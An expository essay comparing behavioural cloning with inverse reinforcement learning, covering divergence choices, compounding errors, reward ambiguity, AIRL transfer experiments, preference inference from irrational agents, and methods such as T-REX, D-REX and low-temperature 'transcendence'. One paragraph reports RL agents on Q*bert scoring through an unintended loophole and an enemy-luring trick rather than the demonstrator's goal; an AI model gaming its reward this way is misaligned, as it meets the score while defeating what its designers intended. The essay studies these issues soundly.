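Each of these divergences is zero when the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that BC and the adversarial methods both recover the demonstrator's policy exactly at the optimum, which makes it puzzling that the adversarial methods do so much better on benchmarks. The explanation must be in what happens when the learner falls short of the optimum.

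### A learner that cannot copy everything

A commenter under *What is narrow value learning?* described a case where the two methods behave differently. A human does X half the time and Y half the time, and the learner can predict the details of X but not of Y. Behavioural cloning does X half the time, and the other half it tries to do Y, fails, and does "some crazy thing". Inverse reinforcement learning learns that X must earn a reasonable reward, since otherwise the human wouldn't do it, and always does X.

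The arithmetic bears this out. Say that Y is one particular output among N, and the learner has no idea which. It does X with probability q and otherwise picks one of the N at random. BC then chooses q to maximise

½ ln q + ½ ln( (1 − q) / N )

N contributes only a constant, so the best q is ½ whether the learner's chance of hitting Y is one in ten or one in a million. The learner produces nonsense nearly half the time, and more training doesn't help.

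Suppose IRL has an accurate reward, under which X and Y are equally good and everything else is terrible. In a one-step problem like this, the soft RL objective is, apart from a constant, the KL divergence between the learner and the distribution that the reward implies, with the learner as the first argument. Dropping one of the human's habits then incurs only a small penalty, as with the clone that always took A. Always doing X gives a divergence of ln 2 (about 0.69). A policy that often guesses at Y does far worse, because it does things the human would never do.

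So the commenter was right that the two methods can act differently even after training. Ho and Ermon's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the learner can choose any policy, including one that does Y. But the difference comes more from the direction of the divergence than from using a reward. If a designer kept the occupancy measures but put the demonstrator first in the divergence, the learner would go back to guessing at Y half the time.

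Ke and colleagues give a more physical example, in which a racing driver steers around an obstacle, sometimes left and sometimes right. The clone can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles with a fixed width, so it steers down the middle and hits the obstacle. They report that GAIL also tends to average between the options, so matching occupancy measures doesn't by itself prevent the problem. They recommend putting the learner's distribution first in the KL divergence, which makes the learner pick one side and stay there.

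The matching definition doesn't determine which learner is the better imitator until someone chooses the divergence. The learner that always goes left omits half of what the driver does, while the one that crashes has a steering angle close to her average. Most people would rather be in the first car, but that preference comes from knowing what steering is for, which isn't part of the definition.

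### Few demonstrations

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with BC on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. For each task they trained a demonstrator with RL on a known cost, then gave GAIL and BC small sets of the demonstrator's trajectories, each about 50 state-action pairs long. On the harder tasks GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the humanoid task it matched the demonstrator with every dataset size they tried, while BC never got above 60%. The exception was a reaching task, where BC needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

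The comparison favours GAIL in one respect, as Ho and Ermon acknowledge. GAIL used about as much simulator interaction as the demonstrator had when learning from the true cost, while BC used none. For a robot or a car, that interaction may be the expensive part. Ho and Ermon also set the weight on entropy to zero in every task except reaching, so the algorithm that people took up was mostly plain occupancy matching.

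GAIL differs from BC in the direction of its divergence and in the states it counts, and either difference could explain the gap. To separate the two explanations, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a method that keeps BC's direction, with the demonstrator first, but applies it to occupancy measures. From experiments on simulated control tasks, they concluded that matching the demonstrator's *states* contributes most to IRL's advantage. Their word "conclusively" is strong for results from one family of benchmarks, but the finding agrees with an older worry about BC.

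### Errors that compound

The worry is that a clone's mistakes take it to places where it makes more mistakes. If the careful driver's clone drifts onto the verge, where she hardly ever goes, its next action may well be worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated it. Suppose that the clone picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, that the task lasts T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

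J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. The square comes from counting. The clone may go wrong at any of T steps, each time with a probability of roughly ε, and in the worst case every later step is bad as well. That makes at most about ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) bad steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001 it comes to about 5, whereas a program sorting 100 unrelated photographs with the same error rate would make 0.1 mistakes on average. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that some tasks really are this bad.

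To remedy this, DAgger lets the learner drive and has the demonstrator label every state it reaches with the action she would have taken. Each new policy trains on all the labels collected so far. The extra loss then grows as uTε, apart from a constant, where ε is the error in the states the learner visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If she can always steer back onto the road within a few steps, u is small and the loss no longer grows with the square of T. If one slip sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and DAgger is no improvement on behavioural cloning.

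IRL addresses compounding errors without asking the driver anything. Ho and Ermon argue that these errors are "not an issue" for IRL because it ranks whole trajectories instead of fitting decisions one at a time. When the learner strays onto the verge during practice, the inferred cost of being there is high, so RL teaches it to avoid the verge or get off it. But this depends on a good cost estimate for states the driver seldom visited, so "not an issue" slightly overstates the case.

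For over a decade, many researchers took the T² bound to mean that BC needs far more demonstrations as tasks get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this doesn't follow. The old theorem still holds, but they measure how likely the clone is to disagree with the demonstrator at any point in a trajectory, rather than how often it errs per step. The two go through the same states until they first disagree. So if the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same state, this probability is the same whichever of them is driving, and the clone can't end up on the verge without first disagreeing with her.

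If the clone trains by making the recorded actions as probable as possible, as in the commuter's example, then with probability at least 1 − δ its shortfall in expected total reward is at most

8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the largest total reward available in a trajectory, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, and n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula, but if each step can earn up to one point, R equals the number of steps. The shortfall then grows in proportion to the task's length, rather than to its square as in the earlier analysis. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that queries the demonstrator, including DAgger, can improve on this growth. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall, scaled for the length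 of the task, stayed level or shrank slightly as the task got longer.

The result depends on conditions that matter for the comparison with IRL. The learner must use the same rule throughout the task, or at least share most of it between steps. If it learns a separate rule for every step, the log term grows with the length of the task, and the error bound again grows with the square of that length. The demonstrator's policy must also be among those the learner considers, which rules out the human with the unpredictable Y and the racing driver with a bell-curve clone. Foster and colleagues extend the result to learners that don't meet this condition, but leave a thorough study of the extension to others.

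The third condition is that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, but the commuter doesn't. A perfect clone of her would choose a different road from hers on 32% of mornings because the two choose independently, so the number of disagreements no longer measures error. Foster and colleagues prove that for variable demonstrators, when rewards come at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can question the demonstrator. The growth is slower when the demonstrator's varying choices make little difference to the total reward. They also cite work in which IRL methods depend less on length than BC does, but there the learner either knows how the world responds to its actions or can practise in it.

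## What does inverse reinforcement learning add when the situation changes?

Every comparison so far has had the learner act in the same environment as the demonstrator. The usual argument for inferring a reward is that the environment may change. Ng and Russell (2000), who proposed some of the first IRL methods in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the reward rather than the policy because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*). The commuter's policy is a pair of percentages for two roads, but if her reward depends on travel time, it also applies to a road that opens next year.

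In the LessWrong thread, Dai noted that IRL, like approval-direction, can produce actions that the human would never have thought of. A commenter agreed, but added that people count IRL as imitation because in many cases they only want the inferred reward to reproduce the human's performance, and don't expect it to hold outside the situations in the training data. The commenter gave adversarial IRL (AIRL) as an exception. Its designers wanted a reward that would work in new environments, so in the commenter's view it does more than imitate.

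On this view, whether a method is imitation depends on what its designer wants the reward for. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, doesn't use this criterion. It calls IRL "a form of imitation learning", although it also contrasts IRL with "direct imitation learning", which learns a policy directly. Still, the reply points to a testable difference, because a reward that reproduces old behaviour perfectly may not produce sensible behaviour in a new situation.

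### The bridge again

With travel time as its only feature, maximum-entropy IRL fitted θ = 0.139 per minute to the commuter's mornings. When the 10-minute route C opens, exp(−θ × minutes) is 1/4 for C, next to 1/16 for A and 1/64 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 21/64, gives

C: 76.2%, A: 19.0%, B: 4.8%

The average journey falls from 22 minutes to about 13. An agent trained by ordinary RL on the same reward would take C every morning. The clone had learned nothing about C, so IRL seems clearly better here.

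But the designer chose minutes as the feature. Another designer might give each road its own score, say 1.39 for A and 0 for B. The difference is about ln 4, so this reward also predicts an 80/20 split and makes the ten recorded mornings exactly as probable as the reward based on minutes does. It contains no information about C. Giving C a zero would be arbitrary, because the old data constrain only the difference between the scores for A and B. Scores of 0 for A and −1.39 for B fit equally well, but a zero would then make C as good as A, whereas under the first scores it would make C only as good as B.

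Richer rewards have the same problem. Perhaps the commuter dislikes driving twice as much as the first model suggests but gets a compensating pleasure from the bakery on B. Perhaps she hates bridges. Each reward in this table fits her ten mornings equally well:

| Reward | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.139 per minute | 76.2% | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| −0.277 per minute, plus 1.39 for passing the bakery | 92.8% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
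| −0.139 per minute, and a dislike of bridges worth 30 minutes | 4.8% | 76.2% | 19.0% |
| A scores 1.39, B scores 0, C scores 0 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| A scores 0, B scores −1.39, C scores 0 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% |

The first row's prediction rests on the assumption that a minute on the bridge bothers her as much as a minute on road A, and that nothing else about the bridge matters. The designer supplied this assumption, which is a reasonable guess about commuters, and the demonstrations determined only the size of θ.

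### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

The commuter's two roads make the problem look like a shortage of data. In longer tasks, some rewards remain indistinguishable however long the demonstrator acts. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the standard case, known as potential-based shaping. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

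r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As long as Φ is bounded, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the change adds the same amount to every policy's score and doesn't change their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, may make the agent choose a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

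Splitting the commute into two steps shows how this can go wrong. At the end of her street, the commuter turns left onto A or right onto B, and then she drives to the office. Her true reward is 0 for either turn, then −20 for driving on A or −30 for driving on B. If γ is 1 and Φ is 0 at the junction and at the office, −20 on A and −30 on B, then the shaped reward is −20 for turning left, −30 for turning right, and 0 for driving on either road. Each route has the same total under both rewards, so no recording of her commute could be evidence for one reward over the other.

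Then the city rebuilds the junction so that a left turn leads to B and a right turn leads to A. A learner with the true reward turns right and drives for 20 minutes, but one that has stored a shaped reward for each turn goes left and drives for 30 every morning. Fu and colleagues prove the general point with a similar three-state example. The second learner goes wrong because it tied the shaped reward to the turn. If it had tied the reward to the road the turn leads to, the reward would have moved with the road and the shaping would have done no harm.

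### A reward that survives new dynamics

Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* from a set of dynamics (rules for how the world responds to each action) if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. In the junction example, the penalty on turns leads to that policy only under the old dynamics.

AIRL tries to separate the true reward from the shaping during training. It uses a second network, as GAIL does, but gives that network's score for each step a fixed form:

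f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb any shaping in the reward, and the designer keeps g as the reward. Without this structure, the score at the end of training is ln π_E(a | s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. For the commuter, that is −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B, which differ by ln 4. These are the same separate road scores as before, shifted by a constant. RL on such a reward reproduces her old habits, and the reward gives it no other goal when the roads change.

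Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under four conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action in a given state must always lead to the same next state, training must reach its optimum, and the environment must be what they call decomposable. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The commuter's environment fails this condition if her day consists of leaving home, taking a road and ending up at home again, because roads A and B are linked to each other but not to home. With no discounting, a learner could then add 5 points to the reward for each road and subtract 5 from the reward for home without changing any prediction. Her record can't show whether she would rather have stayed at home, because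 she never had that option. If she did have it, the condition would hold.

They tested the idea by learning a reward in one environment and then running RL on it in another. The first task was a random world with 16 states. A reward that depended only on states led to optimal behaviour after they changed the dynamics, while a reward that also depended on actions did little better than acting at random. In the second task, an agent had to reach a target in a small maze. During training it had to go round a wall on the left, and in the test it had to go round on the right. In the third, an "ant" (a simulated four-legged robot) learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. Fu and colleagues report these mean scores over five runs, where higher is better:

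| What the learner took to the new environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the states-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. With the other methods, it did not move forwards. The states-only agent still scored less than half of what RL achieved with the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because the AIRL agents could practise in the new environment and the GAIL policy could not. Practice can't fully explain the difference, because the AIRL agent whose reward included actions could also practise there and did about as badly as GAIL.

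Both tasks suit a states-only reward, because the goal is to be somewhere or to move forwards. On a task where a simulated "half-cheetah" had to run and nothing changed between training and testing, the restriction lowered performance. The states-only version of AIRL scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840, slightly above the demonstrator's 1,811. The restriction lowered scores much less on the other three benchmarks. These results support the distinction between the two aims made in the thread's reply, because the states-only reward transferred best but was worse for copying.

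### More environments, and wrong assumptions

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) consider a demonstrator who follows the soft optimal policy, the kind that took A 80% of the time. They prove that, with fixed dynamics, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping, by changes to the reward in places the demonstrator never goes, or by both. The commuter had no way to reach C before the bridge opened, so by this theorem the reward for crossing the bridge could have been anything.

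A designer can narrow down the possible rewards by watching the same person in different circumstances. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) set out a general framework for how one source of data can resolve ambiguities left by another in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose that roadworks stretch route A to 40 minutes before the bridge opens. The commuter should then take B on 80% of mornings if she cares only about minutes, but on about 98% if the bakery reward is right. A few weeks of roadworks would give decent evidence about which reward is right, and so a better estimate of θ to use when C appears.

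Watching how the driver responds to roadworks would not show whether she hates bridges. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the error in a new environment that has two parts. One part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The other comes from features of the reward that none of the training environments could reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments do not reduce it. The paper cites earlier results showing that two environments can be enough to determine the reward, up to a constant, if their dynamics differ enough.

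Their own method chooses the environment for each demonstration, picking the one likely to reveal most about the reward. In a test with 100 mazes, it performed as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. It often selected mazes with no route to any goal. When every goal in an open maze is walled off, the demonstrator wanders at random. The learner can infer from this that she has no preference among the ordinary squares, whereas a clone trained on that maze would have learned to wander.

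IRL also depends on assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses and what she knows. Suppose the designer's map wrongly lists B as a 25-minute road. IRL then fits θ = 0.277 to the same 80/20 split, and it predicts C on 92.8% of mornings instead of 76.2%. The mistake has no effect on how well the learner copies the old mornings, so a test on those mornings wouldn't catch it. BC avoids this error because it doesn't use the map. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers this kind of error together with reward ambiguity, following earlier papers by Skalse and Abate on how sensitive IRL is to it. In the setting that Villin and colleagues study, a mistaken model of how the demonstrator chooses adds an error in proportion to how far she falls short of optimal, so the added error is smaller for near-optimal demonstrators than for most people.

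### Does a clone generalise too?

A defender of BC could reasonably reply that a clone also acts in new situations, and that a well-designed one may act sensibly, so perhaps IRL differs from BC only in degree.

The reply is entirely right about the commuter's choice at her front door. Suppose the designer trains a clone to predict her road from the travel times of whichever roads are open, using a policy in which each road's probability is proportional to exp(−θ × minutes). Her ten mornings are most probable when θ = 0.139, and with that value the clone takes C 76.2% of the time when the bridge opens. This is the same equation as before. The first clone failed on C because its designers gave it one slot per road, just as the second designer's IRL system failed because it had one score per road.

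Any clone can also be turned into a reward function by giving each action the score ln π(a | s). Soft RL on that reward returns the clone's policy under any dynamics. At the last step, a state's value in soft RL is ln Σ exp(score), which here is the log of the clone's summed probabilities, ln 1 = 0. Earlier states therefore also have value 0, so the agent never has a reason to depart from the clone's policy to reach a better state. A reward function can therefore be a restatement of a policy, in which case it transfers no better than the policy does.

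Villin and colleagues found something similar in experiments on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each method had 100 demonstrations. Their reward had a separate entry for every state and every action, much like a separate score for each road. They tested each method in 1,000 new environments and recorded its worst shortfall from the demonstrator's optimal performance, multiplied by 100. When the training environments all differed from each other to a similar extent, the clone's shortfall was 15.1 and IRL's was 18.2, with both trained in a single environment, even though IRL computed a new policy for each test environment. IRL trained in all ten training environments in turn had a shortfall of 3.2. But RIME, which learns one policy meant to cope with varied dynamics and never computes a new one, had a shortfall of only 4.9.

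Varied demonstrations therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice between a reward and a policy. The advantage of variety was less dependable when the training environments differed unevenly. In that case, the clone scored 20.0, IRL that took the environments in turn scored 19.6, RIME scored 24.5, and IRL that chose its environments scored 12.6. The environments were small and artificial, and a reward with better features might have transferred well from just one of them.

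IRL has an advantage when the learner has to work out the consequences of its actions. The front-door example doesn't show this, because there somebody gives the learner the total travel time of each road. Suppose instead that the bridge leaves road A halfway along, and the learner has only a new map. RL can use the map to work out that the next turning saves 10 minutes, because the reward is separate from the learner's model of the world, and the designer can replace the model without changing the reward. An ordinary clone has no step where it works out consequences, so it can't use the new map unless its inputs already include the answer.

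A large enough clone might learn to do that working-out internally, as Dai expected of any imitator that copes with novel situations. The difference would then indeed be one of degree. But BC rewards the clone only for predicting recorded choices, and it may predict those just as well from habit. Another reply in the thread gives the example of current imitation learners encountering a resource they have never seen. They might acquire it, leave it alone or burn it, and nobody could predict which.

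A learner can generalise and still be imitating, so the thread's distinction between the two also needs correcting. The 76.2% for route C is the predicted chance that the commuter herself would take it once the bridge opens. Villin and colleagues likewise describe the purpose of transfer as predicting how an expert would act in circumstances nobody has seen. If a learner takes C on three mornings out of four because she would do so, it has gone beyond her record but is still copying her. It is no longer trying to match her choices if it takes C every morning because C scores highest on her inferred reward.

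## Can a system outperform its demonstrator and still be imitating?

Copying and maximising can lead to different behaviour even on the commuter's two old roads, without the bridge. Soft RL on her inferred reward reproduces her 80/20 split, while ordinary RL on the same reward learns to take road A every morning, which cuts the average trip from 22 minutes to 20.

The designer can also choose a setting in between by multiplying the inferred reward by β before running soft RL, which makes the odds of A against B 4^β to 1. The learner then takes A on 80% of mornings when β is 1, 94% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 3. Raising β makes the learner less like the commuter and, if she cares only about minutes, better at what she was trying to do.

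But they may not be all she cares about. The device in her car would record the same roads whether she took B twice because she missed the turning or because she was dropping her son at school. If she missed the turning, a learner that always takes A saves two minutes a day on average and does what she would have wanted. If she was dropping off her son, the learner saves the same time, but he doesn't get to school on two mornings.

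### Goals and mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this problem is general. They split behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

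Their theorems concern policies that always do the same thing in the same state, so let the commuter's state include the date. Her policy is then a fixed calendar of A days and B days. Every row of this table explains the calendar perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an agent maximising her reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Short drives | Well, except when she misses the turning | A every day |
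| Short drives, and her son at school on certain dates | Perfectly | Follow her calendar |
| Long drives | Badly, usually picking the opposite of what she wants | B every day |
| Nothing (every action scores 0) | By a habit that ignores rewards | Anything |
| To follow exactly this calendar | Perfectly | Follow her calendar |

According to the first theorem, for any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the policy whatever reward function it receives. Most of the paper is about why an observer can't dismiss such planners as silly and choose the simplest explanation instead.

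Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the commuter is enough to compute her calendar, so no pair can be much simpler than the calendar. The pairs in the last two rows need little code beyond the calendar, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic explanation needs more code to specify details such as how often she misses turnings and whether tiredness makes it worse. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a little code, so a pair in which she loves long drives and chooses badly is about as simple as one in which she loves short drives and chooses well.

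The paper proves the results about the silly pairs and the reversed pair, assuming a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. It only conjectures that a realistic pair is much more complex, citing evidence that people judge rationality differently across cultures and even change their own minds about it. The reversed pair is worrying enough without the conjecture, because an agent that accepted that pair would work against the commuter.

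Observing her in more environments doesn't solve the problem either. Roadworks could help separate a taste for the bakery from a dislike of long drives, but only because the designer had already assumed how she chooses. Without that assumption, a planner can also specify how she responds to roadworks.

A designer who only wants to copy the commuter doesn't need to know which row of the table is true, because each row's planner, run on its own reward, reproduces her calendar. The true row matters when the designer keeps the reward but replaces the commuter's planner with a better one, which is the step that lets a learner outperform her.

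### What IRL has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Shah described an attempt to find workable assumptions. In a 2019 paper, he and his co-authors trained a neural network to learn a simulated person's planner and reward together. With no further assumptions, an agent that optimised the learned reward scored about zero on average, which is what optimising a random reward would have achieved in those tasks.

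Their remedy was to assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then either to assume that the person is close to optimal or to find some tasks where the reward is already known. The second option would help with the commuter. If she drives to the station on Saturdays only to catch a train, and still takes the long road one time in five, her weekday B trips are probably lapses too.

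Assuming she is close to optimal rules out the possibility that she loves long drives and chooses badly. It doesn't settle the school question, though, and it may push the designer towards one answer, because the more rational the designer assumes her to be, the more her B days look like errands. The soft model behind θ assumes instead that she errs at random and makes worse errors less often. Shah pointed out that such a model treats systematic mistakes as preferences. If tiredness makes her miss the turning every Monday, a model that includes the day as an input will assign her a preference for B on Mondays.

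### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), observed that under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee the learner will do almost as well as the demonstrator, but "also almost as badly". To remove the upper limit on the learner's performance, they made a different assumption, that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad (speed is good, collisions are bad) but not how much each one matters.

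They then treat learning as a game. The learner picks a policy ψ, and an opponent picks the weights w that make the learner look worst beside the demonstrator:

max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ(π_E) ]

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Matching the demonstrator scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If some policy beats hers on every feature, it scores more than zero and is better whatever the true weights are.

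Syed and Schapire tried this in a simple driving simulator with three features (speed, collisions and leaving the road). One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method matched that rate exactly, while the new method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this too, with 2.23 collisions a second. The new method drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road.

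A third test had no demonstrator, and the new method again drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. On these measures, the learner gained nothing from watching a terrible driver that it couldn't get from the list of features. Its driving is hard to call imitation, even though the algorithm takes demonstrations as input.

The same method reduces to copying the demonstrator when the designer is less sure. A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that the best possible score is then zero and the learner mimics the demonstrator. Something similar happens if the commuter's designer lists minutes saved and trips past the school as two good things. Taking A more often than she does means fewer trips past the school, and taking B more often saves fewer minutes. The opponent can put all the weight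 on whichever got worse, so the safest policy is her own 80/20 split.

### Ranking the demonstrations

The commuter could also just say which mornings went badly. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on that kind of information. It takes demonstrations in order from worst to best and trains a network to give each state a reward, so that better demonstrations get higher totals. If R̂(τ) is the total for trajectory τ, the model's probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i is

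exp R̂(τⱼ) / [ exp R̂(τᵢ) + exp R̂(τⱼ) ]

Training learns a reward that makes the given ranking as probable as possible, and RL then maximises that reward. Brown and colleagues contrast a reward that "explains" the ranking with one that merely "justifies" the demonstrations, which is what ordinary IRL looks for. A reward of zero everywhere can justify any behaviour, but it can't explain why one demonstration is better than another.

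Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, tried to do without the human ranking. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator and then makes the clone take random actions at varying rates. They assumed that more randomness means worse performance, so D-REX ranks the trajectories from least to most random and passes them to T-REX.

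The researchers tested both methods on Atari games, using partly trained RL agents as demonstrators. The two studies used different demonstrations, and each score is the best average from three training runs:

| Game | Best demonstration (T-REX study) | T-REX | Best demonstration (D-REX study) | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 59 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 134 | 247.9 |
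| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 720 | 801.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 850 | 22,543.8 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, including two with simulated robots. The rankings in T-REX's main experiments came from the true game scores, which are better information than most designers would have. When paid workers ranked pairs of videos instead, they agreed with the true order 63% to 88% of the time, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

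The Q*bert scores look like the most impressive improvements in the table, but they are weak evidence that either method worked out what the demonstrator was trying to do. T-REX's agent found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained, and T-REX's learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game. D-REX's agent exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

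Brown and colleagues also show that the system is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if the gap between the best possible performance and the demonstrator's exceeds the error from imperfect RL plus 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the learned reward. With γ = 0.9, the commuter's expected total on the minutes-only scoring is −220, and always taking A would give −200. If RL works perfectly, 20 must exceed 20ε, so the guarantee holds only if the learned reward is accurate to within a minute on every road. If she really was taking her son to school on the right days, she may already be doing as well as anyone could. In that case the gap is zero and the condition can't be met.

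D-REX could still get the school run wrong. A noisier clone of the commuter takes B more often, up to half the time when it chooses entirely at random. If the data contain only the roads, D-REX will learn a low reward for B, whatever her reason for taking it. More generally, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in complex domains.

At least some researchers see no contradiction between imitating a demonstrator and outperforming her, since they use the name "better-than-demonstrator imitation learning". Later work uses "imitation learning" in the same way. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes the goal of imitation learning as a policy that mimics the demonstrator, then proposes an algorithm that rewards the learner for exploring states away from the demonstrations. It reports better-than-demonstrator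 results on Atari games and simulated robots. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a flawed demonstrator as an inherent problem of imitation learning, because algorithms that ignore the flaws copy her mistakes. This usage is consistent under the demonstration-based definition, but under the matching definition these methods start from imitation and then deliberately depart from it.

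### Predictors that beat the people they learned from

A clone can outperform its demonstrator, just as a reward-maximiser can. When the commuter's clone is set to output only its most probable action, it beats her average by two minutes without inferring a reward or having access to the travel times.

Designers usually control this with a *temperature*, written τ here. A common method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the clone samples from the probabilities it learned, and near τ = 0 it almost always takes the most likely action. At τ = ½ the odds of A against B are 0.8² to 0.2², or 16 to 1, the same as with β = 2. For a single choice like hers, lowering the clone's temperature is therefore equivalent to scaling up the inferred reward. The two differ in longer tasks, because RL can choose an unusual action to get a later reward, while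 a low temperature only favours actions that were already common.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in chess in *Transcendence*. They trained networks called ChessFormers to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. Each network was trained only on games between players rated up to a maximum of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The records contained the moves and results, but no player ratings, board positions or rules. They then rated each network from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

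At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

A system trained on several demonstrators can outperform each of them by averaging out their errors. Suppose three players each misjudge a different third of all positions and play the right move everywhere else, so each is right 67% of the time. In any position, two of the three play the right move, so a network trained on their pooled games gives that move a probability of two thirds. Sampling from the network at a temperature of 1 is right 67% of the time, no better than the players. Always taking the most likely move is right every time, because it amounts to a majority vote. If all three players misjudge the same positions, the vote is wrong there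 too, and the network does no better than they do.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. If every player is equally represented in every position, a network that has learned the data perfectly reproduces the players' average distribution of moves. At a temperature of 1, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, the network can outperform the best player, even if it learned from a single demonstrator who usually acts well and errs at random.

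In the chess experiments, the gain came mostly from relatively few positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder differently. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 network did not improve because its data were less varied. They found less variety in that group's moves, but could measure it only in positions that came up often.

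Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed this up using invented facts to control what each writer knew. They trained a small language model on text from simulated writers. With 100 writers who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its likeliest answer. Only about 20 writers knew a typical fact, but the right answer was still the most common one because the other 80 made scattered, random errors. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to 20%.

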